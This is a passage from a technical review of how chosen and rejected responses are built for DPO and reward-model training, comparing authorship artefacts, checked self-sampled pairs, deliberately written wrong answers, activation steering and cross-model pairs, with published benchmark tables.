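Researchers encountered a similar problem with authorship when testing reward models, which score responses for use in reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called RewardBench. Its mathematics part has 447 pairs, each with a correct reference solution written by a person and a wrong one written by a version of GPT-4. A reward model passes if it scores the correct solution higher.

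Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, objected that the correct and wrong solutions looked too different. People often skip steps, so human solutions tend to be shorter. Their steps may also be in a different order, which a token count would not detect. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes human solutions that state a conclusion before the steps supporting it, because their writers had already solved the problem. Models more often write the steps in the order they reach them.

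Kim and colleagues built a replacement called RewardMATH. GPT-4 rewrote each correct human solution, and various models supplied nine wrong ones. A reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. *AceMath* (2024) compares scores on the two benchmarks:

| Reward model | RewardBench (chance 50%) | RewardMATH (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.70% | 20.50% |
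| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.87% | 22.15% |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.90% | 37.27% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 95.97% | 68.53% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.52% | 51.34% |

Little of the fall comes from having nine wrong solutions to beat instead of one. A model that wins 98.7% of single comparisons would win all of nine independent ones about 89% of the time, far above ArmoRM's 20.5%. But the wrong solutions also changed, and some may have been more convincing than GPT-4's, so the table cannot show how much of the fall comes from removing the human style.

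A difference in authorship can also make a good reward model score badly. The last model in the table did worst on RewardBench but beat three of the others on RewardMATH. *AceMath* suggests that the model gave human solutions lower scores because they left out steps.

Scores on RewardMATH also correlated strongly with how well a language model did after training with each reward model, while scores on RewardBench correlated only weakly, according to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. A follow-up, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), recommends keeping differences between chosen and rejected responses, other than correctness, as small as possible.

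Those reward models' scores show that a model can prefer the human solution to a wrong model solution in almost every pair and still be poor at telling right mathematics from wrong. The models had not trained on the RewardBench pairs, however, so their scores do not show what DPO would learn from those pairs.

### Sampling both responses and checking them

If the model writes both responses, authorship no longer predicts whether a response is chosen or rejected. The builder samples several answers to each question and uses the gold answer only to mark them right or wrong. For the Australian question, "It's Canberra" could become the chosen response and "It's Sydney" the rejected one, both in the model's own style.

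In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems from Llama-2-70B-chat and marked a solution as right if its final number matched the gold answer. For each problem, they formed ten pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution. Their loss adds a supervised term on the chosen solution to the DPO loss. After each round, the trained model wrote the solutions for the next.

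| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Supervised, on the gold solutions | 63.5% |
| Supervised, on the model's own right solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO on the checked pairs | 61.8% |
| DPO with the supervised term, same pairs | 73.1% |
| The same with new pairs, after four rounds | 81.6% |

Ordinary DPO on the checked pairs improved the model, but less than supervised training on the gold solutions did. The chosen solutions became less likely during DPO training, and adding the supervised term prevented this. Two solutions from the same model can share much of their wording, so their gradients may overlap heavily. When they do, DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one.

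Pang and colleagues also added the human-written gold solution to each problem's set of right answers, in case the model had found none. When the model never solved a problem, the chosen response in every pair is a human solution, so the chosen and rejected responses still differ in authorship on the hardest questions. The comparison includes no DPO run with gold solutions as the only chosen responses, so it does not show how much the matched style contributed.

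Checking solutions against the reference answer can mislabel them. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still counts as right, and strict matching may count a correct answer as wrong because of its form. *AceMath* gives the example of 1/2 and 0.5. To build pairs for a reward model, *AceMath* scored the supposedly wrong solutions with an existing reward model and drew only from the lowest-scoring ones, which are less likely to be right. This raised the average score from 67.07 to 67.41, so the mislabelled solutions probably did little harm in that dataset.

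### Rejecting the most frequent wrong answer

A hybrid method uses the gold answer as the chosen response and a model answer that has been checked and found wrong as the rejected one. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used it as a baseline when they trained models to recall facts. They sampled 16 answers to each question and rejected the most frequent wrong one. If a model asked for Australia's capital answered "Sydney" nine times, "Canberra" five times and "Melbourne" twice, the pair would be "Canberra" over "Sydney". This avoids rejecting a known correct answer and targets the model's most common mistake.

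The chosen and rejected responses still come from different sources, but the difference is probably small. The prompt told the model to answer with a single name or term, as concisely as possible, so a sampled answer would look much like a reference answer.

The table gives the average accuracy of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The third row shows their accuracy after repeated training on their own correct answers, and the last row shows it after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

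| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| Supervised, on gold answers | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Supervised, on own right answers | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| DPO, gold over most frequent wrong answer | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

DPO added 0.7 to 1.6 points on the first three datasets and nothing on SimpleQA, which was too hard for every method. Unlike the unchecked pairs on QuALITY and AToKE, these pairs did not make the models worse on average, but the models learned very little from them.

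Yang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the fixed pairs. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling, so it can reward a right answer that the model rarely produces, while DPO uses only mistakes the model made before training. But DPO's accuracy on Natural Questions stayed flat even on the training questions. The learning rate may have been too low or the training too short, so this baseline is weak evidence against fixed pairs.

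The marking may also have caused some trouble. Yang and colleagues used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge whether answers were right, and compared its judgements with human ones on 200 answers. It never accepted an answer that people considered wrong, but it marked as wrong 16 of the 120 that they considered right. Such errors make test scores conservative, but they are harmful when building pairs, because a right answer marked as wrong can become the rejected response. Choosing the most frequent "wrong" answer increases this risk, since a correct answer that the model has learned well may be the one it gives most often.

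## Wrong answers written on purpose, and how close to keep them

Using a model's own mistakes as rejected responses requires sampling until it gets an answer wrong, then checking that the answer is wrong. Writing wrong answers on purpose makes the label more certain, but it can introduce the same artefact into every rejected response, such as the extra length of HaluEval's wrong answers.

### Four ways to write a wrong answer

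| Method | Starting point | Rejected response | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one fact | The gold answer | The same text with one error | A detail that no longer fits the rest |
| Ask for a low-scoring answer | The question and an instruction | A deliberately poor answer | Curtness, vagueness or a remark about the score |
| Steer the model's activations | The question | An answer pushed away from honesty or helpfulness | Poorer writing if the push is strong |
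| Break a puzzle's rule | The correct grid or the program behind it | A plausible but wrong grid | Stray cells, or the same few kinds of error |

Changing one fact turns "The capital of Australia is Canberra" into "The capital of Australia is Melbourne". The two sentences match in length, tone and layout, and differ only in the city. Longer answers are harder to edit cleanly. If the gold answer is "Canberra, a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne", replacing the first word gives "Melbourne, a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne", which contradicts itself, as a distractor does when the correct explanation is attached to it. The edits may also follow a pattern. If the editor always substitutes the country's largest city, the model can learn to avoid largest cities, which would mislead it about countries like France, where the largest city is the capital.

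In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) get low-scoring answers by putting one of two instructions before each request. The first asks for a top-notch response that deserves 10 out of 10, and the second for a good response that deserves a lower score, such as 3. The finished pair contains the request and both responses but not the instructions. For the Australian question, the first instruction might produce "The capital of Australia is Canberra, where Parliament has met since 1927" and the second "Probably Sydney, one of the big ones anyway".

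The model might also take "3 out of 10" as a request for a lazy answer and write just "Canberra". That answer is correct, so anyone building pairs from a question dataset still has to compare the low-scoring answer with the gold one. Xu and colleagues used open-ended requests, which have no gold answer, and relied on the instructions to make one response better than the other.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ICON²*, change the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the network. They ran 1,024 requests through a model twice, once with the instruction "You are an honest assistant" and once with "You are a dishonest assistant", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The main direction in these differences, u, represents honesty. They found directions for helpfulness, harmlessness and general quality in the same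 way. Then, as the model wrote each response, they shifted its activations z in layers 10 to 20:

```
chosen response:     z + 0.10 · u
rejected response:   z − 0.05 · u
```

Each pair takes only two generations, with no instruction present. But the shift pushes the model away from honesty in general rather than towards a particular error, so the rejected response may still be correct. Chen and colleagues scored pairs for 20,000 requests with a reward model, and the chosen response scored higher in 93.5% of them.

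The puzzles in *DiARC* are grids of coloured cells, which the model reads and writes as digits. The simplest method of making a wrong answer alters the correct grid with one of 28 operations, such as shifting everything sideways, thickening the shapes or scattering noise over 5% of the cells. A second method reverses one step of a program that solves the puzzle. In the third, GPT-5.4 rewrites the program's rule into something close to its opposite.

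These methods also need checks. Filling the holes in a grid that has none changes nothing, so the chosen and rejected answers would be identical and the pair would have no effect. Adding noise leaves stray cells, which a model could learn to avoid without working out the rule.

The grid operations fall into four families, and all four helped about equally. Across three models and five benchmarks, they raised the average score from 56.3% after supervised fine-tuning to between 58.0% and 58.4%. GPT-5.4's edits had less consistent effects. On the 400 puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, training with edits to 200 puzzles gave lower scores than training with edits to 100 or 400. The difference is between two and four puzzles per model, so it could easily be chance. *DiARC* attributes it to GPT-5.4 repeating a few types of edit, which can dominate a small dataset. If so, edits to 100 puzzles should have given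 the lowest scores, but they worked about as well as edits to 400.

### The manner that a bad instruction leaves behind

The preference pair leaves out the instructions, but they still affect the responses. A model told to be helpful may open with "I'm happy to help!", and one told to be unhelpful may be curt as well as wrong. DPO can then widen the margin by training the model to favour the greeting. The general bad instruction in *ICON²* can change much more than the facts, because it allows answers to be boring, vague and offensive as well as untruthful.

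Chen and colleagues compared pairs made with opposing instructions to pairs made by steering along the general-quality direction. The table gives the share of pairs with a positive margin at three points in DPO training. The last column gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the model's response to each of 805 requests is better than its own.

| Model and pairs | Step 50 | Step 150 | Step 600 | Win rate |
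|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before DPO | – | – | – | 5.59% |
| Llama-3-8B, opposing instructions | 87% | 99% | 99% | 5.90% |
| Llama-3-8B, steering | 56% | 75% | 86% | 16.07% |
| Qwen2-7B, before DPO | – | – | – | 9.95% |
| Qwen2-7B, opposing instructions | 83% | 99% | 99% | 9.75% |
| Qwen2-7B, steering | 54% | 76% | 85% | 17.24% |

With opposing instructions, the models soon ordered almost every pair correctly but hardly improved. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned superficial cues. That is plausible, but they infer it from the speed of learning rather than from a count of greetings or other cues in the responses. The bad responses may instead have been so bad that the models had little to learn from rejecting them, just as a model that is already polite gains nothing from learning not to be offensive.

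Steering may not remove the manner entirely, because the direction u comes from the same kind of opposing instructions. The version in the table did about as well as a standard method in which the model writes five responses and a reward model picks the best and worst (16.5% for Llama and 17.2% for Qwen). Adding the directions for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness raised the win rates to 23.2% and 20.0%.

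Paired instructions worked better for Xu and colleagues. One round of training raised Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 23.4%. Adding the 10-out-of-10 instruction at test time, without training, raised it to 22.5%, about half of that gain. The model also sometimes referred to the instruction in its responses, writing "Okay, here is a 10-score answer", and Xu and colleagues used a text search to remove such responses from the training data.

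Their two instructions are also much more alike than those in *ICON²*. Both ask for a good response and differ mainly in the score. This may be why the pairs were more useful, though the two projects also used different models and losses.

### Generated reviews and real ones

In personalised writing, the chosen response is text that a particular user wrote. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used LLaMA-2-7B and Amazon book reviews to compare two kinds of rejected response, real reviews by other users and reviews generated by a language model. Neither kind of review is a wrong answer, but the experiment tests whether generated text can replace real text as the rejected response.

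The scores below measure how closely the trained model's reviews match the user's own. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-L counts shared words that appear in the same order, and METEOR also allows for variations in wording. EG-UG is Jin and colleagues' method, which selects pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality but that the model does not yet rank confidently.

| Training and rejected responses | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
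|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, real reviews | 0.360 | 0.152 | 0.323 |
| DPO, generated reviews | 0.332 | 0.135 | 0.314 |
| EG-UG, real reviews | 0.375 | 0.162 | 0.344 |
| EG-UG, generated reviews | 0.386 | 0.176 | 0.299 |

Jin and colleagues call real and generated reviews comparable for most methods, but with ordinary DPO, real reviews did better on all three measures. Authorship could explain this difference, because only the pairs with generated reviews also contrast a person's writing with a model's.

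Generated responses hurt performance more on the other tasks. When Jin and colleagues trained with DPO, using users' texts as chosen responses and generated ones as rejected, ROUGE-1 was lower than after supervised fine-tuning alone for paper abstracts (0.249 against 0.367), product reviews (0.327 against 0.441) and headlines (0.164 against 0.224).

### Shared words before and after the error

A model may learn differences in authorship, tone or length instead of the error, so the obvious remedy is to make the rejected response nearly identical to the chosen one, leaving the error as the only difference to learn. A distant negative such as "That's Perth, on the west coast" is easy to distinguish from the gold answer, but the city is only one of many differences the model could use to distinguish them.

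Near-identical responses also have a drawback when shared words follow the error. Shared words before the error cancel in the first update, but those after it have different contexts. If the chosen response is "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the rejected one is "Melbourne is the capital of Australia", DPO raises the probability of the shared words after "Canberra" and lowers it after "Melbourne". The network probably represents these two contexts similarly, so the decrease can partly undo the increase, or even make the correct sentence less likely. In a long worked solution with an early mistake, this could affect hundreds of tokens.

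Two responses can also be close in quality without sharing many words, and most experiments on closeness vary quality.

### How bad the rejected response should be

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this by sampling 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scoring them with a reward model. For each prompt, they calculated the mean score μ and standard deviation σ, then picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring and those scoring nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They trained four models with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings, for a total of 84 runs.

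Rejecting the response at μ − 2σ generally worked best. Xiao and colleagues repeated some of the runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives the model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which started at 23.75%.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
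| μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% | – |

The rejected response's exact position matters less than the headline result suggests. When the highest-scoring response is chosen, the win rate changes by less than a point between μ − 2σ and μ, which could be chance on a test of 805 requests. Both extremes do clearly worse. Rejecting the lowest-scoring response lowers the win rate by about 7 points compared with μ − 2σ, and rejecting one that is almost as good as the chosen response lowers it much more.

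Xiao and colleagues attribute the first loss to saturation. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), and the logistic function flattens when its input is large, which leaves little to learn. But saturation in the reward model's scores cannot directly weaken the training signal, because those scores are used only to select the pairs. They don't enter the DPO loss, whose margin starts at zero for every pair.

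The training curves are better evidence. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest loss but not the best model, which suggests that the pairs were easy to separate for unhelpful reasons. For example, the worst of 400 responses may be cut off or garbled, and a model that rarely writes such text gains little from learning to reject it.

Two of the methods for writing bad answers also limit the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Steering the rejected responses ten times as hard would have put the chosen response ahead in 99.8% of pairs instead of 93.5%, but Chen and colleagues kept the weaker setting because they expected a very large gap to make the responses too easy to tell apart. Xu and colleagues narrowed the gap as training went on, asking for rejected responses with a score of 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and a higher score in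 the third. The win rate reached 25.9%, compared with 23.7% when they asked for a 3 in every round.

The poor results at the other extreme do not show that a one-word edit is a bad negative. When two responses have nearly the same score, the reward model may have ranked them in the wrong order, or they may be equally good. Neither problem arises when an edit changes "Canberra" to "Melbourne", because the correct answer is already known.

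### Whether the chosen response matters more

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of one response in each pair while holding the other fixed. Raising the quality of the chosen response consistently improved the trained model, whereas changing the quality of the rejected one made little difference. The model also improved when they raised the quality of both responses and kept the gap between them the same.

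Much of Xiao and colleagues' evidence agrees with this. In their recommended method, the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five samples, and the chosen one is the highest-scoring of a larger number. Increasing that number from 5 to 200 steadily improved three of the four models, and the fourth got worse only between 100 and 200. The rejected responses came from the same five samples throughout, so the gain must have come from improving the chosen ones. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages about 1.2σ below the mean, within the range where the exact position hardly mattered.

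The two papers conflict over the worst responses. Pan and colleagues' conclusion implies that using the lowest-scoring of 400 samples as the rejected response should do little harm, but doing so lowered Llama's score by 7 points. The quality of the rejected response may therefore matter little over a wide range but a lot at the extremes.

Rewriting terse or badly written gold answers can improve the chosen responses, but it must not make them differ in style from the rejected responses.

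### Scoring a pair by gap and distance

Huang and Goyal combine quality and wording in a single measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

```
DCRM = [σ(reward gap) − 0.5] / (edit distance + log-probability distance + 1)
```

Here σ is again the logistic function. The reward gap is a reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The edit distance is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. The log-probability distance is the absolute difference between the responses' log-probabilities under the reference policy. A pair scores highly if the responses differ a lot in quality but little in other ways.

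Huang and Goyal trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on different versions of UltraFeedback and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the model's improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone, −0.51 for the edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability distance. DCRM was the best predictor of improvement, but only slightly better than the log-probability distance. The datasets also differed in which models had written the responses, which could account for part of the correlation.

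They then used DCRM to select new pairs from existing samples. For LLaMA-3.2-1B's own responses, the average edit distance fell from 434 tokens to 356 and the average reward gap from 0.042 to 0.036. The trained model improved even though the reward gap was smaller. This is compatible with the results of Xiao and colleagues, who measured differences in score but not in wording.

These experiments provide little evidence about one-fact edits, because even after the new selection, the average pair was hundreds of edits apart. Suppose "Canberra" and "Sydney" are one token each, with log-probabilities of −2 and −1, and the reward gap is 0.028, the average for LLaMA-2-7B's own responses. The denominator of DCRM is then 3, and DCRM is about 50 times the average for those responses. The benefit of a higher DCRM already seemed to level off within the range that Huang and Goyal tested. If the reward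 model fails to detect the error and rates both cities equally, DCRM is zero, even though the pair contains exactly the right contrast.

### The ideal distribution of rejected responses

A formula from Pan and colleagues gives the model that would minimise the DPO loss for given chosen and rejected responses:

```
π_DPO(y|x)  ∝  πref(y|x) · [π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x)]^(1/β)
```

π⁺ and π⁻ are the distributions from which the builder draws the chosen and rejected responses, and the formula assumes that the two draws are independent. The result for self-play fine-tuning is a special case in which the rejected responses come from the reference policy. If π* is the model that the builder wants, rearranging the formula gives the rejected distribution that would produce it:

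```
ideal π⁻(y|x)  ∝  π⁺(y|x) · [πref(y|x) / π*(y|x)]^β
```

A theory of DPO from May 2025 centres on π*/πref, the inverse of the ratio in brackets. This quantity, called "differential information", represents what the model has to learn to get from the reference policy to the target.

Suppose the reference policy answers "Canberra" 40% of the time, "Sydney" 50% and "Melbourne" 10%. The target is 80%, 10% and 10%, and the chosen responses follow the target distribution. At β = 1, the ideal rejected responses are the reference policy's own answers. At β = 0.1, about 77% of the ideal rejected responses would be "Canberra", the correct answer, with 12% "Sydney" and 10% "Melbourne". At this β, the formula raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power, so a small difference between the two distributions is enough to reach the target.

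Pairs from a question dataset never look like this, because every rejected response is supposed to be wrong. Training that reached the minimum of the loss would therefore overshoot the target, which is good for correctness but harmful for length or tone.

The formula also applies to features that training should leave unchanged, such as length. If the target and the reference policy differ only in which city they name, the ratio in brackets does not depend on length, and the ideal rejected responses have the same distribution of lengths as the chosen ones, though the two responses in a pair can still differ. Two independent samples from the same model can meet this condition on average, provided that right and wrong answers tend to be equally long. Swapping one city for another in the chosen response keeps the length about the same in every pair, but it makes the rejected response depend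 on the chosen one, which breaks the formula's assumption of independence. The theory therefore supports matching the two sets of responses in style, but it does not settle whether each rejected response should be a near copy of its chosen one.

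## Rejected responses taken from a different model than the chosen ones

A strong model's answer to a question is usually better than a weak model's, so a dataset builder can always label the strong model's response as chosen and the weak model's as rejected, without comparing the two. This also works for open-ended requests that have no gold answer. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs is an early example. According to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the dataset's chosen responses come from GPT-4 and its rejected ones from LLaMA-13B, a much smaller open model.

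### How often the stronger model's answer is better

The rule can fail on individual questions. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from the data-labelling software company Argilla, describes using GPT-4 Turbo to score both responses, in shuffled order, for all 12,859 pairs in orca_dpo_pairs. The rejected response scored higher in about 2,000 pairs and the two responses tied in about 4,000, so the rule held in only slightly more than half the dataset. The true share may be lower, because a GPT-4 model was judging GPT-4's answers and could have been biased towards its own style.

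Argilla swapped the labels of the 2,000 reversed pairs, then removed the ties, the pairs whose chosen response scored below 8, and questions that closely matched GSM8K. A model trained on the remaining 5,922 pairs reportedly outperformed one trained on the full dataset, but Argilla made these changes together, so it is unclear how much the corrected labels contributed.

With a question dataset, responses can be checked against the gold answer, and keeping only the pairs with one right and one wrong response makes every label correct. But the chosen responses can still come mostly from the strong model. Suppose it answers 90% of questions correctly and the weak model 40%, with independent errors. Only the strong model is right on 54% of questions, and only the weak model is right on 4%. The strong model therefore wrote the chosen response in 54 of every 58 pairs kept, so a model that recognised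 only its style could order 93% of them correctly.

Datasets labelled by people or by a judge model also contain disputed labels. Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model to score both responses in every pair from five open DPO datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. ORPO already includes Argilla's relabelled pairs, according to the documentation of Oumi, a training library. ORPO's builder had also filtered the chosen answers for "gptisms", phrases typical of GPT models.

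A disagreement between the label and the reward model does not show which is wrong. The reward model had also been trained on UltraFeedback, so it was not a fully independent check. Djuhera and colleagues still found its disagreements useful for filtering HelpSteer3, a newer dataset. Keeping only the pairs where the label and the reward model agreed raised the average benchmark score from 51.5 to 52.3 for a Llama model and from 58.5 to 58.8 for a Qwen model. Keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered both scores by about a point, although that filter also left fewer pairs.

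The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer disputed labels. Its rejected responses are programs with deliberate bugs. However, only the chosen versions contain explanatory comments, and in some pairs the comments are the only difference. A reward model's scores can therefore match a dataset's labels even when the dataset has an obvious artefact.

### Similar general scores, very different safety

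Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of building pairs by training six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on general and safety data, then ran DPO for three passes over pairs built from 10,000 prompts. For the general comparison, they took the prompts from UltraFeedback and evaluated the trained models on five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. For any one model, the average score varied by no more than 2 percentage points across the seven methods.

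Some individual scores changed much more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 47% on MMLU after training on UltraFeedback's original pairs, but 37% after training on pairs that each contained one GPT-4o response and one of its own. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 39% to 50%, which kept the average nearly constant.

For the safety comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the models again on prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and tested them on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the percentage of responses with a score of 5.

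| Source of the responses | What set the label | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen answer over the model's own | Source | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o over the model's own | Source | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger open model over the model's own | Source | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
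| Pool of the six small models | Reward model | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Pool of eleven models, including GPT-4o | Reward model | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Dataset's original pairs | People | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| The model's own answers only | Reward model | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

Training on the model's own answers produced the fewest harmful responses in every case. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 16%, compared with 56% when GPT-4o supplied the chosen responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, and that pairing responses from different models lets the trained model exploit superficial differences between the responses.

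The labelling method is another possible explanation. In the first three rows, responses were labelled by their source, and nobody checked which of the two was safer. In the last four, people or a reward model compared the responses, and each of these methods beat all of the first three for every model. Since the models had already had safety training, some of their own answers were probably refusals. Automatically labelling these as rejected and an outside answer as chosen would have trained the models against refusing, much as DPO trained against correct answers on QuALITY.

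Comparing the pool of eleven models with the model's own answers better isolates the effect of authorship, because a reward model set the labels in both cases. The average rate is 22% for the pool and 14% for the model's own answers, a much smaller gap than the one between GPT-4o pairs (54%) and the model's own answers. With only 100 requests, the differences of 2 or 3 points for three of the models could be chance, though the difference is in favour of the model's own answers for all six.

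### An easy distinction without a known cue

Wang and colleagues have two further reasons to suspect a shortcut. The first is the training loss, which fell almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses. When the model itself wrote both the chosen and rejected responses, the loss fell slowly and stayed relatively high. They used a β of 0.1, at which even a loss of 0.05 requires a margin of about 30, so the models were separating the GPT-4o pairs very strongly and early.

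The second is a linear classifier, which scores each response by a weighted sum of numerical features. Wang and colleagues trained it to output 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, the scores for the two groups clustered at 1 and 0 with almost no overlap. On pairs from a single model, they overlapped considerably. Across all the datasets, models gave the fewest harmful answers when trained on pairs that were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that very easy pairs teach superficial patterns, while very hard ones may contain too little information about safety.

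Chosen and rejected responses can be easy to separate even when the difference between them is substantive. If GPT-4o refused every harmful request and the smaller model complied with all of them, a classifier could separate the responses perfectly by recognising refusals, which are what the pairs should teach. Harmful-answer rates above 50% make this explanation unlikely, but they do not show what the models learned instead.

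Wang and colleagues tested three possible cues by changing the pairs and retraining. They used pairs in which the dataset's chosen answer was paired with the model's own answer. The starting rate for these pairs was 51%, the figure for Llama-2-7B in the table.

| Change to the pairs | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols removed | 60% |
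| Equal relevance to the prompt, as scored by GPT-4 | 53% |

None of the changes clearly helped. Matching answer lengths made almost no difference, although length was a plausible cause because the models' own answers had been much longer than the dataset's. With 100 requests, even the increase to 60% could be due to chance.

These tests do not rule out length or formatting as part of the problem. If length, formatting and tone can each identify the chosen response, removing one still leaves the other two, and Wang and colleagues never removed several at once. They also ran the tests on different pairs from the GPT-4o pairs whose loss they had examined. The cue is therefore still unknown. If the main fault was that some rejected answers were safer than the chosen ones, changing length or formatting would not have fixed it.

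### One extra bold heading

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about pairs from different models. They propose that DPO can learn from the difference, or delta, between two responses even if neither is as good as what the model already writes. Training the model to prefer the better response can improve the model even though supervised fine-tuning on that response would make it worse.

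Geng and colleagues' simplest experiment uses bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 of these when asked to include some, and they trained it on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
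| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the number of sections in the model's output towards the number in its training responses. DPO trained on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses and pushed the number far beyond that in either, until the model was turning nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels almost eliminated headings, and training on pairs with equal numbers of sections left the model about where it started.

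Geng and colleagues treat headings as a stand-in for quality, so they count 81 headings as a success, but the result should concern anyone trying to avoid artefacts. Training on chosen responses with one more heading than the rejected ones made the model write about fourteen times as many headings, even though the chosen responses had fewer headings than the model's usual ones. A dataset builder therefore cannot dismiss a small formatting difference just because the chosen responses look normal.

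### Two weak models that improve a stronger one

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general training. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed supervised fine-tuning, and took about 265,000 prompts from its makers' preference dataset. A small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. The original dataset used responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000.

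The table gives average scores on 11 general tests and 6 safety tests. Higher is better for both.

| Preference pairs | General | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 85.5 |
| Original Tülu 3 dataset | 63.0 | 87.3 |

The best of the small-model datasets matched the original, even though Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores only 57.5 on the general tests. About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where style can affect scores. But the model had learned more than style, since its accuracy also rose from 31.2% to 42.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 76.0% to 83.4% on GSM8K.

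The size rule was also about as reliable as the labels in the audited datasets. GPT-4o agreed with it in 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. When Geng and colleagues replaced the rule's labels with GPT-4o's, the general average fell from 63.4 to 62.9. This suggests that a moderate number of wrong labels did little harm to their models, as long as the chosen response was better on average.

In a test of 21 pairings of Qwen models, the benefit of a larger difference in quality levelled off once GPT-4o rated the chosen responses about 0.55 points higher than the rejected ones on a five-point scale. Two pairings, which took chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from the 32-billion or 14-billion model, made the trained model worse than it was before DPO. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that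 the model was unlearning good behaviour because even the rejected responses were better than its own.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a student and two teachers that answer yes-or-no questions using a weighted sum of features. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels, and the average training step is:

```
average step  ∝  θc/|θc| − θr/|θr|
```

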